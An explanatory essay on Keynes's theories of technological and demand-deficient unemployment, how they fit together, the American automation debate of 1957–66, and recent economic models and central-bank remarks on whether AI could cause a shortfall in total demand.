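# Keynes on technological unemployment, deficient demand and the AI demand-shortfall argument

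## Keynes's two accounts of unemployment, 1930 and 1936

The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1883–1946) gave two accounts of mass unemployment. In his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he described "technological unemployment", which arises when industry finds ways of saving labour faster than it finds new uses for it. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he argued that unemployment can persist because households and firms spend too little to buy potential output, which is what the economy would produce at full employment.

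Both accounts have come up again in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers fear that machines will take over so much paid work that wages shrink and total spending then falls short of what the economy can produce. How far Keynes supports them depends on how his two accounts fit together.

### The essay of 1930

Keynes developed the essay's long-run argument before the slump. He first presented it in 1928 as a talk to several small societies, including the Political Economy Club at Cambridge. He expanded his notes into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, and the weekly *Nation and Athenaeum* printed the essay in two parts on 11 and 18 October. According to the economists Pecchi and Piga in *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), he added the reference to the oncoming Depression when he revised the text for Madrid.

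Keynes defined technological unemployment as unemployment "due to our discovery of means of economising the use of labour", when that discovery is "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, even rapid improvements in machines need not keep anyone out of work for long if new uses for labour are found equally fast. To show how quickly labour-saving was advancing, he noted that factory output per head in the United States was 40 per cent higher in 1925 than in 1919, and he thought it safe to say that technical efficiency in Europe was growing by more than 1 per cent a year. He expected similar gains in farming soon.

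Keynes had nothing comparable for the speed at which new uses for labour appear. Bibow (2024), in a paper that reuses the title *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, points out that Keynes's essay does not investigate how people find these uses. Keynes nevertheless went straight on to call the trouble "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and to predict that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. "Temporary" is therefore a forecast based on the record of economic growth and on Keynes's confidence that people would take part of the gain as shorter hours, not on a theory of how displaced workers find jobs.

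In the essay's second paragraph, Keynes attributed the unemployment of 1930 to several causes, not to machines alone. He wrote that technical efficiency had been rising "faster than we can deal with the problem of labour absorption", that the standard of life had improved a little too quickly, and that the world's banking and monetary system had been "preventing the rate of interest from falling as fast as equilibrium requires". He put the resulting waste at no more than 7½ per cent of national income but did not divide it among the causes.

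The complaint about interest rates came from *A Treatise on Money*, the two-volume work Keynes published that same autumn. As he later summarised it, the book defined the "natural rate of interest" as the rate that keeps saving equal to investment. Investment here means spending on new capital goods such as factories, houses and railways, not buying shares. When the market rate stays above the natural rate, firms spend less on new capital than the public saves, business receipts fall below costs, and firms lay people off. So the essay already contains an explanation of unemployment based on weak spending, separate from the one based on technology, though Keynes gave it only half a sentence. He also did not think the slump would pass if left alone. Pecchi and Piga quote a May 1930 article in which he called for "a very active and determined policy".

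### The Chicago lectures of 1931

Keynes expanded on that half-sentence the following summer. He sailed for the United States on 30 May 1931 to give three lectures on unemployment for the Harris Foundation in Chicago, according to *An American Visit*, a chapter of his *Collected Writings*. In the lectures, *Unemployment as a World Problem* (Keynes, 1931), he traced the slump "wholly to the breakdown of investment throughout the world".

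Keynes compared what firms pay out with what they take in. Firms pay out wages, rents and interest, which make up the public's income, and the public either spends or saves that income. Firms take in the public's spending on consumer goods plus other people's spending on new capital goods. Consumer spending appears on both sides and cancels, so business as a whole makes an abnormal profit when investment exceeds saving and a loss when saving exceeds investment. In Keynes's example, which used invented American figures, the public saves $9 billion a year, and a drop in investment from $10 billion to $5 billion turns an abnormal profit of $1 billion into a loss of $4 billion. Firms then cut output until it reaches a low level at which it can stay, which he called "a kind of spurious equilibrium".

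Keynes's evidence on timing included an index of American construction that fell from 100 in 1925 to 88 in 1929 and 64 in 1930. He dated the start of the decline to early 1929, before the Wall Street crash. The causes he listed included interest rates higher than borrowers could hope to earn back and the using-up of the best projects, but not labour-saving machinery.

Technological change appears instead in his last paragraph, in a new role. Keynes observed that it lets a community produce the same goods with less effort and ought to make everyone better off. But it also leads to what he called "the dilemma of a rich country", in which it becomes "more and more difficult to find an outlet for our savings". Higher productivity raises the income that a fully employed community would earn. People save more out of a higher income, and someone has to find enough worthwhile projects to use the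 savings. More projects become worthwhile only if long-term interest rates fall. Keynes's example was the electrification of the British railways, which nobody believed would pay with money borrowed at 5 per cent but which would indisputably pay at 3 per cent.

This is the closest Keynes came to joining the two accounts. Labour-saving methods here threaten employment by generating savings, whereas in the essay they threatened it by abolishing jobs. In 1931 he still lacked a theory of what level of employment an economy settles at and why it might stay there.

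### Effective demand

In chapter 3 of the *General Theory*, Keynes defined effective demand using two functions of N, the number of people at work. The aggregate supply function, Z = φ(N), gives the sales revenue that would just make it worthwhile for firms to employ N people. The aggregate demand function, D = f(N), gives the revenue firms expect if they employ N people. Both are net of what firms pay one another for supplies. While D is greater than Z, firms gain by hiring, and they stop when the two are equal. Effective demand is the value of D at that point.

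The older doctrine, usually known as Say's law, was that supply creates its own demand. In Keynes's notation, this means that D equals Z at every level of employment. If so, a shortage of customers can never hold back firms as a group, and competition among them raises employment until no more labour is available at wages workers will accept.

Keynes rejected this by splitting demand in two. One part, D₁, is consumption. It depends on the community's income and so on the number at work, through a relation he called the propensity to consume and wrote χ(N). The other part, D₂, is investment. Employment can then settle only where

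φ(N) − χ(N) = D₂,

that is, where investment equals the difference between what output must earn and what consumers will pay for.

The rest of the argument depends mainly on Keynes's claim that when income rises, people consume more, "but not by so much as income". The marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra pound that people spend on consumption, is therefore below one. Keynes explained in chapter 18 that as real income grows, present needs become less pressing and people have more to spare above their accustomed standard of living. If firms hire more workers and set all of them to making consumer goods, people will spend only part of the new wages and profits on those goods, and the firms will make a loss. They can keep the extra workers only if somebody buys the rest of the output as capital goods.

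Keynes argued that saving does not automatically lead to investment. In chapter 16 he compared an act of saving to a decision not to have dinner today. The person who skips dinner does not order a dinner for next week or a pair of boots for next year, so the cook loses a sale and no other producer gains one. Firms decide how much to invest by comparing the return they expect from new equipment with the rate of interest, and a fall in today's sales does not raise that expected return. The investment that firms want to make therefore need not match what the public would save at full employment. If it is smaller, output and income fall until the public saves only as much as firms invest. Firms then have no reason to hire or dismiss workers, so unemployment can persist. Keynes thought full employment could still come about "by accident or design".

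### An illustration

In this invented example, prices stay the same and an economy has 100 workers, who each produce one unit when employed. Households always consume 80 per cent of income. If Y is income and I is investment, then Y = 0.8Y + I, so Y = I ÷ 0.2. Investment is 20, so income is 100 and everyone has a job.

Suppose better machinery now raises output per worker by a tenth, while investment stays at 20 and households still consume 80 per cent of their income. Spending stays at 100, and firms can produce 100 units with about 91 workers (100 ÷ 1.1), so about nine people lose their jobs. Full employment now requires sales of 110 units. At an income of 110, households would consume 88, so investment would have to rise to 22. If investment stayed at 20, households would have to consume 90, or about 82 per cent of their income.

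| | Output | Workers employed | Consumption | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new machinery | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After it, with spending unchanged | 100 | about 91 | 80 | 20 |
| Full employment through more investment | 110 | 100 | 88 | 22 |
| Full employment through more consumption | 110 | 100 | 90 | 20 |

Keynes stated the general rule in chapter 10: employment can rise only in step with investment, unless the propensity to consume changes.

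The nine people without work fit both of Keynes's accounts. They fit the 1930 definition because a way of saving labour has arrived and nobody has found a new use for theirs, and they fit the 1936 theory because more spending would bring them all back to work. Only the 1930 definition would fit if spending reached 110 and the nine still could not fill the vacancies, a case economists call structural unemployment.

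The result in this example depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that firms do not pass the whole saving on to customers. If competition forced them to, prices would fall by an eleventh, the same 100 of money spending would buy 110 units, and nobody would lose a job. Keynes had argued in 1931 against letting incomes follow prices down, because debts fixed in money become harder to repay. But he was thinking of wage cuts, and his objection has less force where productivity lowers prices and money wages hold steady.

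The other assumption is that households consume 80 per cent of income whoever receives it. If the 91 remaining workers earn the same wage as before, total wages have fallen by 9 per cent while total income is still 100, so profits have risen. If the owners of firms save a larger share of their income than workers do, consumption drops below 80 and more than nine people lose their jobs. Keynes said little about this channel in either account at this level of generality. In chapter 18 he took the forces that determine the distribution of income as given. Pecchi and Piga quote the economist Robert Solow, who called Keynes's "utter lack of interest in distributional matters" in the essay a serious flaw.

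### How the accounts fit together

Keynes may have been answering different questions in the two works. Bibow comes close to this reading when he observes that deficient effective demand plays no role in the essay's look into the future. Keynes mentioned the slump there, then set it aside and wrote about what makes countries rich over a century: technical progress, capital accumulation and population. In the *General Theory* he did roughly the reverse, taking "the existing technique", the skill of the workforce and the stock of equipment as given and asking what determines employment at a particular time. He added that he was not assuming these things to be constant, only leaving out the effects of changes in them. On this view, the essay is about potential output and the book is about how much of it people actually produce, so the two don't contradict each other.

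That fairly describes most of both works. But the essay opens with a diagnosis of current unemployment, and the *General Theory* has several passages about what happens to employment as a society accumulates wealth over decades. In these places the two works address the same subjects and give different answers.

The remark about interest rates might suggest that the 1936 theory was already present in 1930. There is some continuity: the essay, the Chicago lectures and chapter 3 all contain the thought that interest rates may fail to fall fast enough. Keynes himself is the best witness against making more of it. In chapter 17 of the *General Theory* he withdrew the natural rate of interest as he had defined it in the *Treatise*. He had overlooked, he wrote, that there is a different natural rate for every level of employment. An economy with a tenth of its workers idle can have saving equal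 to investment just as a fully employed one can. He had not understood at the time that "the system could be in equilibrium with less than full employment". (The natural rate in modern usage, the real interest rate at which spending is just enough for full employment, is closer to what he proposed in 1936 to call the neutral or optimum rate.)

When Keynes complained in 1930 that interest was not falling as fast as equilibrium required, he meant that banks were delaying a return to full employment. By 1936 he thought that an economy could be in equilibrium and have mass unemployment. In 1930 he had identified the right variable, the interest rate, but did not yet have the theory that would make its slow fall alarming. *Keynes in transition*, a 2023 conference paper by Jespersen, describes Keynes at the time of the 1930 essay as "mid-stream", because he still treated saving as the source of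 investment and did not yet worry about aggregate demand. His phrase "spurious equilibrium" in the Chicago lectures looks like a further step towards the 1936 view, though the word "spurious" suggests he was reluctant to accept it. Skidelsky (2017), in *How would Keynes have analysed the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009?*, still considers the *Treatise* arguably a better guide than the *General Theory* to what Keynes would have made of that recession.

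The biggest change between the two works is in whether Keynes treats unemployment as temporary. Near the end of the essay, he named four things that would govern the pace of progress: control of population, avoidance of war, trust in science, and the rate of accumulation, which depends on the margin between production and consumption. The last, he wrote, "will easily look after itself, given the first three". Chapter 3 of the *General Theory* treats that same margin as the source of unemployment. Keynes now argued that the richer a community is, the wider "the gap between its actual and its potential production" tends to be. A poor community consumes nearly everything it makes, so modest investment is enough to keep it fully employed. A rich community saves more, but it already owns most of the capital it can profitably use.

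Arithmetic alone does not support this. If the households in the illustration still consume 80 per cent of their income when the community is eight times as rich, which was Keynes's upper forecast for 2030, investment has to rise from 20 to 160, which is still a fifth of income. Finding enough investment becomes harder relative to income only if people consume a smaller share as they grow richer, or if profitable projects become scarcer. Keynes asserted both in chapter 3 but gave no figures there for either.

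In chapter 16 Keynes considered the extreme case, a society with so much capital that any more would earn nothing. He assumed that interest rates could not fall below some floor and that people would still want to save at full employment. Firms that tried to keep everyone employed would then make losses, and employment would fall until the society was so poor that its total saving was zero. Keynes wrote that a rich country in this position would "suffer the fate of Midas". He put the practical floor for long-term interest rates at perhaps 2 or 2½ per cent, and he cited Britain and the United States since the First World War as actual examples of the problem.

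Keynes made all this conditional on laissez-faire, however. If interest rates were held at the level that full employment requires and the state regulated the growth of capital, he guessed that a well-run community could make capital so plentiful that it earned almost no return "within a single generation". He still expected the abundance he had promised in 1930, if anything sooner, but he no longer believed that a country would reach it without deliberate management.

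Bibow would soften even that contrast. He warns against reading "easily look after itself" as an endorsement of laissez-faire, because Keynes had already argued in the *Treatise* for using monetary policy to balance saving and investment. On Bibow's interpretation, Keynes meant only that managing the economy would be easier than controlling population, science or war. Keynes's complaint about interest rates in the essay's second paragraph makes this plausible. But he still wrote "easily", and by 1936 he no longer thought the job easy. Bibow himself notes that the *General Theory* introduces the possibility of lasting stagnation, which is absent from the *Treatise*.

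Keynes's reasons for the change were partly historical. In chapter 21 he argued that growing population, invention, the opening of new lands, business confidence and frequent wars had kept demand for capital high through the nineteenth century. That demand kept employment tolerable, though well short of full, at long-term interest rates that wealth-owners would accept, typically around 5 per cent. He believed the return on new capital had since become much lower, so a reasonable level of employment might require a lower interest rate than wealth-owners would accept.

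That list includes invention among the things that supported employment. New machinery reduces the labour needed per unit of output, but it also gives firms something to spend money on. In the illustration, if the machinery that displaces nine workers also leads firms to invest 22 a year instead of 20, all nine are back at work. Keynes doubted in 1936 that investment would be large enough in future, but he did not claim to have proved that it would fall short. He wrote in chapter 18 that long periods of unemployment were "a fact of observation" about the world so far, and "not a necessary principle which cannot be changed".

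## Whether technological unemployment is structural or due to weak demand

Unemployment is demand-deficient if more total spending would remove it. It is structural if it persists when total spending is adequate, because workers' skills, location or cost to employers do not suit the available jobs. Economists distinguish the two by asking what would happen if spending rose. Demand was too weak if firms would hire the displaced workers without inflation accelerating, but the unemployment is structural if firms would instead compete for people who already have jobs, pushing up wages and prices ever faster while the displaced workers stay idle.

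A bookkeeper who loses a bank job to new software may have skills that many other firms could use. If those firms have too few orders to hire anyone, the bookkeeper stays out of work until spending picks up. In that case, the unemployment lasts because demand is weak, even though software caused the layoff.

A typesetter who knows only hot-metal printing has worse job prospects once every newspaper sets type by computer. If people buy more newspapers, publishers hire more staff who can run the computers. Once everyone with that skill has a job, further spending only raises their pay, and the typesetter needs training or another trade. Demand still matters a little, because a publisher that cannot find experienced staff has a reason to train someone.

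Suppose a translator needs $80 a day to live on and software does a day's translation for $50. The translator has the skill and firms have the work, but no firm will pay more than $50. If spending on translation doubles, firms buy twice as much software, unless computing capacity becomes so scarce that a day's translation by software costs more than $80. By the test, this unemployment is structural, and the obstacle is cost. But the usual remedies for structural unemployment, training and help with moving, are useful only if the translator could earn $80 in another occupation, and there may be none if software undercuts people in most occupations. Meanwhile, the translator has stopped buying things, so other firms lose sales. A government could restore those sales by paying the translator an income. Total spending would then be adequate, but the translator would still have no job. The two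 labels were made for people who could earn a living once some obstacle was removed, so they are of little use in describing someone who could not.

### The argument over re-employment

The optimists argue that money saved on one product is spent on another. If a machine makes cloth cheaper to produce, either the price falls and customers have money left for other goods, including new ones, or the price stays up and the owner has extra profit to spend or invest. Either way, someone has to make what the money buys. According to a 1942 article by the economist Hans Neisser, excerpted in EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014), the economist J. R. McCulloch put forward an early version of the argument in 1825, and Paul Douglas and Aaron Director revised it in 1931. Neisser described the argument as Say's law applied to labour, meaning that if there cannot be too many goods in general, there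 cannot be too many workers. Douglas and Director allowed for "temporary" unemployment while prices, spending and workers adjusted.

David Ricardo once believed that machinery benefits every class, but he withdrew that opinion in a chapter added to the third edition of his *Principles* in 1821. In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages for workers who produce food and other necessaries. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of the year he is as rich as before, but £7,500 of his wealth is now a machine, and he has only £5,500 for the next year's wages. The workers he used to pay with the other £7,500 lose their jobs, although his profit has not fallen.

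Ricardo's example assumes that employers can pay wages only out of a fund they have already saved, an idea economists later abandoned. John Stuart Mill's version of the point has held up better: "Demand for commodities is not demand for labour." Customers can spend as much as before but support fewer jobs if the things they buy take less labour to make. Neither Ricardo nor his followers expected this to cause mass unemployment. According to Neisser, they thought growing capital would normally re-employ displaced workers, and that it was possible but unlikely that it would fail to.

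Neisser found little merit in either older theory. He had a higher opinion of a more modest claim by later economists, who ruled out technological unemployment only in a long-run equilibrium where wages, prices, interest rates and equipment have all fully adjusted. But he argued that even this claim does not settle the question as clearly as its supporters thought. One reason for doubt is that a wage of $50 might well clear the market for translators, but nobody could live on it.

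The historian Gregory Woirol writes that by the late 1940s, economists who wrote on technological unemployment agreed, on the basis of Keynes's theory of effective demand, that no mechanism guarantees displaced workers new jobs. On this view, whether they find work depends on how much demand grows over the long run. In a single industry, employment rises only if sales volume grows faster than output per worker. If output per worker rises by 10 per cent and prices fall in line with labour costs, the industry needs extra staff only if sales volume rises by more than 10 per cent.

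On American farms, output per worker grew by 5.7 per cent a year between 1947 and 1964 but output grew by only 1.4 per cent, so the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) gives these figures. It is the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which Congress set up to study automation. Employment in the whole economy still rose by more than a fifth between 1947 and 1965, so demand elsewhere created more jobs than farming lost. But the commission thought that too many of those who left farming had little schooling and no skills that city employers wanted, and had moved from rural poverty to urban poverty.

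### The 1920s and 1930s

Americans were already worrying about technological unemployment before the Depression. The census of manufactures counted fewer factory workers in 1923 than in 1919, and fewer again in 1925. According to a statement quoted in *Unemployment in the United States*, a record of testimony, these declines "conjured up a new spectre, technological unemployment". Woirol found that from 1927 to 1929 most economists answered that savings on one product pay for another. From 1933 to 1940 they relied more on the argument that displaced workers would find jobs if wages and prices could adjust.

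Neisser reported in 1942 that his preliminary investigations had convinced him that popular opinion "vastly exaggerates" how much unemployment was technological. He warned against using the unemployment rate to settle the theoretical dispute, because other forces had been creating jobs at the same time. He compared this to doubting gravity because few people are seen falling towards the centre of the earth.

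Productivity growth also counts against blaming machines for the unemployment of the 1930s. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress found that output per hour grew about 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965, when unemployment was far lower. Wartime government spending brought full employment within a few years, which suggests that most of the jobless of the 1930s had usable skills. But the war is a poor test of the other condition, that inflation should not accelerate, because the government drafted millions of people and controlled prices.

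### The American debate of 1957 to 1966

After the Korean War, American unemployment rose from about 3 per cent and was higher at each business peak than at the last. A recession raised it to 7.1 per cent by May 1961, and many commentators blamed automation, as Conversable Economist recounts. That year Federal Reserve chairman William McChesney Martin called for retraining and warned that "massive monetary and fiscal stimulation" aimed at structural unemployment would cause inflation. President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers instead blamed "inadequate demand", according to TIME's *The Economy*.

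The most ambitious statistical test came from a 1961 staff study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee, written mainly by Edward Kalachek. *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979), which takes the opposing side in the debate, describes the test. Kalachek reasoned that if structural change had raised unemployment since mid-1957, the increase would be concentrated among blue-collar workers and in goods-producing industries. He used the 1948–57 record to calculate "expected" unemployment rates for particular occupations and industries in 1960, and a later version did the same for 1962. Actual unemployment was lower than expected in most of the groups he considered vulnerable to technology, and it had risen less among blue-collar workers as a whole than past experience implied.

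Killingsworth complained that Kalachek had refuted a theory nobody held, since he and other "structuralists" had never said that structural change suddenly sped up in 1957 or that demand was adequate between 1957 and 1960. The objection is fair because, if mismatch had been growing slowly since the war, the 1948–57 record would already have included some of it, making the "expected" rates too high to reveal it. Kalachek's result is good evidence against a sudden break in 1957 but weaker evidence against a slow deterioration.

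The Council agreed that structural unemployment existed but saw no sign that it had increased. It blamed unemployment on "fiscal drag". In a recovery, a progressive tax system raises revenue faster than the government raises its spending, and this had repeatedly stopped growth before the economy reached full employment. It therefore wanted a large tax cut, eventually worth $13 billion, to bring unemployment down to 4 per cent. It expected the groups and places with the most unemployment to gain most. It did not oppose training, but thought it could achieve little while jobs were scarce, and that employers would train people themselves as jobs became plentiful.

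Killingsworth thought the Council had too much faith in the labour market. He argued that the decline of farm work and the growth of education, health care and research had "twisted" the demand for labour away from people with little schooling. Many workers had adapted, but more and more slowly, and unemployment was rising among the less educated while it fell among the better educated. A general rise in spending would create jobs for both groups, so firms would probably run out of skilled workers and inflation would start before unemployment fell to 4 per cent.

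Unemployment was 5.4 per cent when Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964. It fell to about 5 per cent by the end of that year, 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965 and 3.3 per cent by early 1969. Many economists thought this settled the argument. Killingsworth replied that they were crediting the tax cut with everything that had happened since, and offered his own breakdown of the fall in unemployment.

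| Cause of the fall in unemployment, 1964–69, by Killingsworth's estimate | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vietnam War: men drafted, and others who enrolled as full-time students | 0.9 |
| Government work and training schemes, whose members counted as employed from 1965 | 0.5 |
| Changes in the definition of unemployment in 1967 | 0.2 |
| Remainder, including the tax cut | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.1 |

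On these figures, unemployment would have fallen only to about 4.9 per cent without the war, the schemes and the new definitions. He added that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries, and that employment of less-educated men fell between 1965 and 1969 despite the boom.

He was right that the tax cut did not account for the whole fall in unemployment, but his breakdown is weaker evidence about demand in general than it seems. Unemployment had already fallen by 1.3 percentage points by the end of 1965, before most of the draft's effect and before the 1967 change in definitions. Defence orders also add to demand, so if they put blue-collar workers back in jobs, those workers had been unemployed for lack of demand for what they could make. Inflation helps to date when weak demand stopped being the main problem. Consumer prices rose by less than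 2 per cent in 1965 and by more than 5 per cent in 1969. The fall in unemployment to about 4 per cent therefore nearly meets the test for demand-deficient unemployment, but the further fall to 3.3 per cent does not. The drop in jobs for less-educated men remains the best evidence for structural unemployment, since it happened when employers had strong reasons to hire.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, whose members included Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther, sided mainly with the Council. It reasoned that unemployment will rise unless output grows as fast as output per hour and the labour force combined, less any fall in average working hours. The commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, with hours falling slowly, so output would have to grow by more than 4 per cent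 a year. Output had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising.

The arithmetic does not explain why output grew slowly, because output would also have grown slowly if firms had wanted to expand but could not find suitable workers. The commission therefore relied on what happened afterwards. Once policy became expansionary, growth rose to more than 4.5 per cent a year and unemployment fell to 4 per cent. The commission concluded that technology does much to determine who loses a job and where, while total demand determines how many people are out of work and for how long. In its words, "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It said no confident answer was possible about whether new jobs were moving beyond the reach of the unskilled. It also recommended public jobs for the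 "hard-core unemployed", so it did not expect demand to put everyone in work.

Official opinion later reversed. Killingsworth notes that in 1963 the Council's chairman said structural problems would not prevent full employment, while in 1978 a later chairman said policy had to target them. Unemployment was almost the same when they made these statements, at 5.6 per cent and 5.7 per cent respectively.

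### What central bankers said in 2026

Two Federal Reserve governors took Martin's side in February 2026, applying the argument to AI. Barr (2026) said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that unemployment could be higher even in a healthy economy if AI permanently reduces demand for many kinds of work. He argued that monetary policy can deal with a downturn but not with the structural forces that determine long-run employment. He expected the disruption to be painful but fairly short. He also described a more extreme possibility, a "jobless boom" in which a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". Those people would be in the same position as the translator or the typesetter.

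A week later, Cook (2026) applied the same reasoning to interest rates in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*. She said that in a productivity boom, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack" (idle workers whom more spending could put to work). Lower rates might then add to inflation without curing the unemployment, and education and workforce policies might work better.

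Cook's argument is sound if the people AI displaces resemble the typesetter or the translator, but strong growth does not show that they do. If output per worker rises by 4 per cent a year and the labour force by 1 per cent, output has to grow by about 5 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. An economy growing at 4 per cent would look strong, yet more people would be out of work every year, and more spending might re-employ them. The 1966 commission explained the unemployment of the late 1950s in much this way. Inflation is a better guide than growth, and in early 2026 it was a reason for caution about rate cuts. Barr put it at 3 per cent, against a target of 2 per cent, though he attributed much of the recent pressure to tariffs. There has also been little AI unemployment so far. In November, according to MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026), Sarah Hunter of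 the Reserve Bank of Australia still saw little evidence of large effects on total employment in advanced economies.

The Standard's *Feds Cook says AI triggering big changes* reports that other Federal Reserve officials argued that higher productivity could allow lower interest rates. Their argument is about inflation. When each worker produces more, costs rise less, so the central bank can permit more spending. That spending would not necessarily create jobs for the people AI has displaced.

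In November the Federal Reserve's chair described scenarios that could produce both kinds of unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026). In one, automation replaces some jobs while the economy grows quickly, and unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. In another, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises further. The second would be a familiar shortage of demand, usually met with lower interest rates. The first is harder to classify, because unemployment above the full-employment level normally means slack, but Cook had warned that unemployment caused by AI might not be slack.

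Barr acknowledged that policymakers could struggle to tell the two apart as changes happen, and that some parts of the labour market might face structural change while others face cyclical change. The balance could also shift over time. Cook said that heavy investment in data centres and chips was supporting demand and might have raised the neutral rate of interest (the natural rate in its modern sense). But she thought the rate could fall later if a larger share of income went to well-off consumers, who tend to save more.

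## The argument that AI could cause a demand shortfall

The fear that AI could leave firms short of customers rests on four premises:

1. AI cuts labour income faster than new work restores it.
2. The income that workers lose goes to people who spend less of it.
3. Investment and other spending do not fill the gap.
4. Prices, interest rates and government policy do not adjust enough to close it.

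If all four premises hold, total spending falls below potential output. The gap Keynes described between income and consumption widens, in this case because income has shifted to different recipients. If a premise is only partly true, the shortfall may be small.

### How a productivity gain could lower output

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model the argument with two kinds of household. Workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists own all the capital, earn no wages, and value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. The richer they become, the more of any extra income they save. Firms use labour for some tasks and machines for others, and AI raises the share of tasks that machines can do. In this model, that share equals capital's share of income, and workers receive the rest.

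Suppose output starts at 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to capitalists. Workers spend all of their 60 on output. The other 40 is sold only if capitalists' consumption and investment add up to 40. In the simplest version, firms invest just enough to replace worn-out machines and the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed. Capitalists' consumption then depends on their wealth, which depends on capital income. Their consumption and investment together equal capital income only when that income is 40.

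Now AI raises the capital share from 0.40 to 0.43. If output stayed at 100, capitalists would receive 43, but their consumption and investment would come to little more than 40, and firms could not sell everything they made. Firms therefore cut production until capital income is back at 40. Output Y must satisfy 0.43 × Y = 40, so Y is about 93. In general,

new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ new capital share,

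which here means a fall of about 7 per cent. Capitalists end up with the same income as before. Workers' income drops from 60 to about 53, because they get a smaller share of a smaller total.

Allowing firms to choose how much to invest does not change the result. Automation encourages them to buy more machines, but weak sales discourage them, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. In Fornaro and Wolf's calibration, the same rise in the capital share would eventually raise output by 10 per cent, to 110 instead of 93, if the central bank kept everyone employed. The 10 per cent is an assumption, because Fornaro and Wolf set the productivity of machines to produce it. They aimed for a figure between pessimistic and optimistic estimates of what AI will add.

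Fornaro and Wolf fixed the real interest rate to show what happens if policy does nothing. They write that they are not predicting a slump or calling it the most likely outcome.

### Why firms would automate anyway

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition prevents firms from holding back on layoffs, even if layoffs shrink the market. They attribute this to a demand externality, in which a firm that replaces workers keeps the whole cost saving while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

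In a hypothetical case, four firms share the same customers. Each employs one worker at $100 a day in a job that AI could do for $60. A worker who is laid off finds other work at $20 a day, and so loses $80 a day in income, $60 of which would have been spent on these firms' products. Each layoff therefore saves the firm that makes it $40 a day but costs each of the four firms $15 a day in sales.

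| Firms that automate | Change in daily profit, each firm that automates | Change in daily profit, each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| One | +$25 | −$15 |
| Two | +$10 | −$30 |
| Three | −$5 | −$45 |
| Four | −$20 | none left |

Each firm gains $25 a day by automating, whatever the others do. But if all four automate, each is $20 worse off than at the start. A promise not to automate would not last, because every firm gains by breaking it. A single company that owned all four businesses would bear the full $60 loss, so it would keep its workers. In this model, more competition therefore makes the problem worse.

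The model explains firms' incentives better than it explains a slump. In the basic version, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that a task yields the same output whether a person or AI does it, and that the price falls until everything sells. Weak demand therefore lowers profits but leaves no goods unsold and no machines idle. The model also covers only one sector, and neither the owners nor the AI supplier spends anything there. When they let owners spend some of their profits in the sector, the externality shrinks, but it cannot disappear if, as in the example, a layoff reduces sales by more than it saves in costs.

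They expect a model of the whole economy to show a larger problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending in every sector. But owners and AI suppliers also spend in other sectors, so the problem could be larger or smaller. Fornaro and Wolf's model of the whole economy contains the same externality. Output falls in their model because wages adjust slowly and the central bank does not respond.

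### Whether new work replaces the lost wages

In the past, new kinds of work roughly made up for the tasks that machines took over. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, simulates what might happen if AI takes over tasks faster than new work can replace them. Chen adds a feedback loop in which firms with disappointing sales automate faster to protect their margins, which cuts wages and sales again.

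Chen ran the simulation 2,000 times, drawing the speed of AI progress, the rate at which new work appears and the other settings at random. In the median draw, new work absorbed the displaced labour. In about 14 per cent of draws, demand fell short by more than 30 per cent. Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast. The 14 per cent is not the probability of a crisis, because it depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the settings. In Chen's equations, households also consume only 15 cents of an extra dollar of capital income, although Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents, and the lower figure makes the feedback stronger. The simulation is more useful for showing that the bad outcomes come when firms adopt AI quickly and new work is slow to appear.

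American employment showed little sign of this at the start of 2026. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a trading firm's note published in February, put unemployment at 4.28 per cent and found that job postings for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year. Daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the Reserve Bank of Australia's Hunter took much the same view in November.

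However, employment totals can miss the early stages. Chen points out that firms may respond to AI by leaving posts unfilled, which is harder to see than layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a more visible case, the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Such cases show what some employers intend, but not whether the people they dismiss find equally good work.

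Chen also compared wages across 22 groups of occupations. Between 2019 and 2023, wages grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, but this was also true between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI could have caused it. After Chen subtracted the earlier trend, the remaining slowdown was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Employment growth had no clear link to exposure to AI. The data end in 2023, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the AI systems of 2026.

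The labour share in American business has fallen by about 19 per cent since its 1960 peak, to 56 per cent in 2024 on the measure Chen uses. Most of that decline came before modern AI. The fall in Fornaro and Wolf's scenario is smaller, at 5 per cent (from 60 to 57 per cent), but half of it happens within a year. At the average pace since 1960, the whole fall would take about 16 years.

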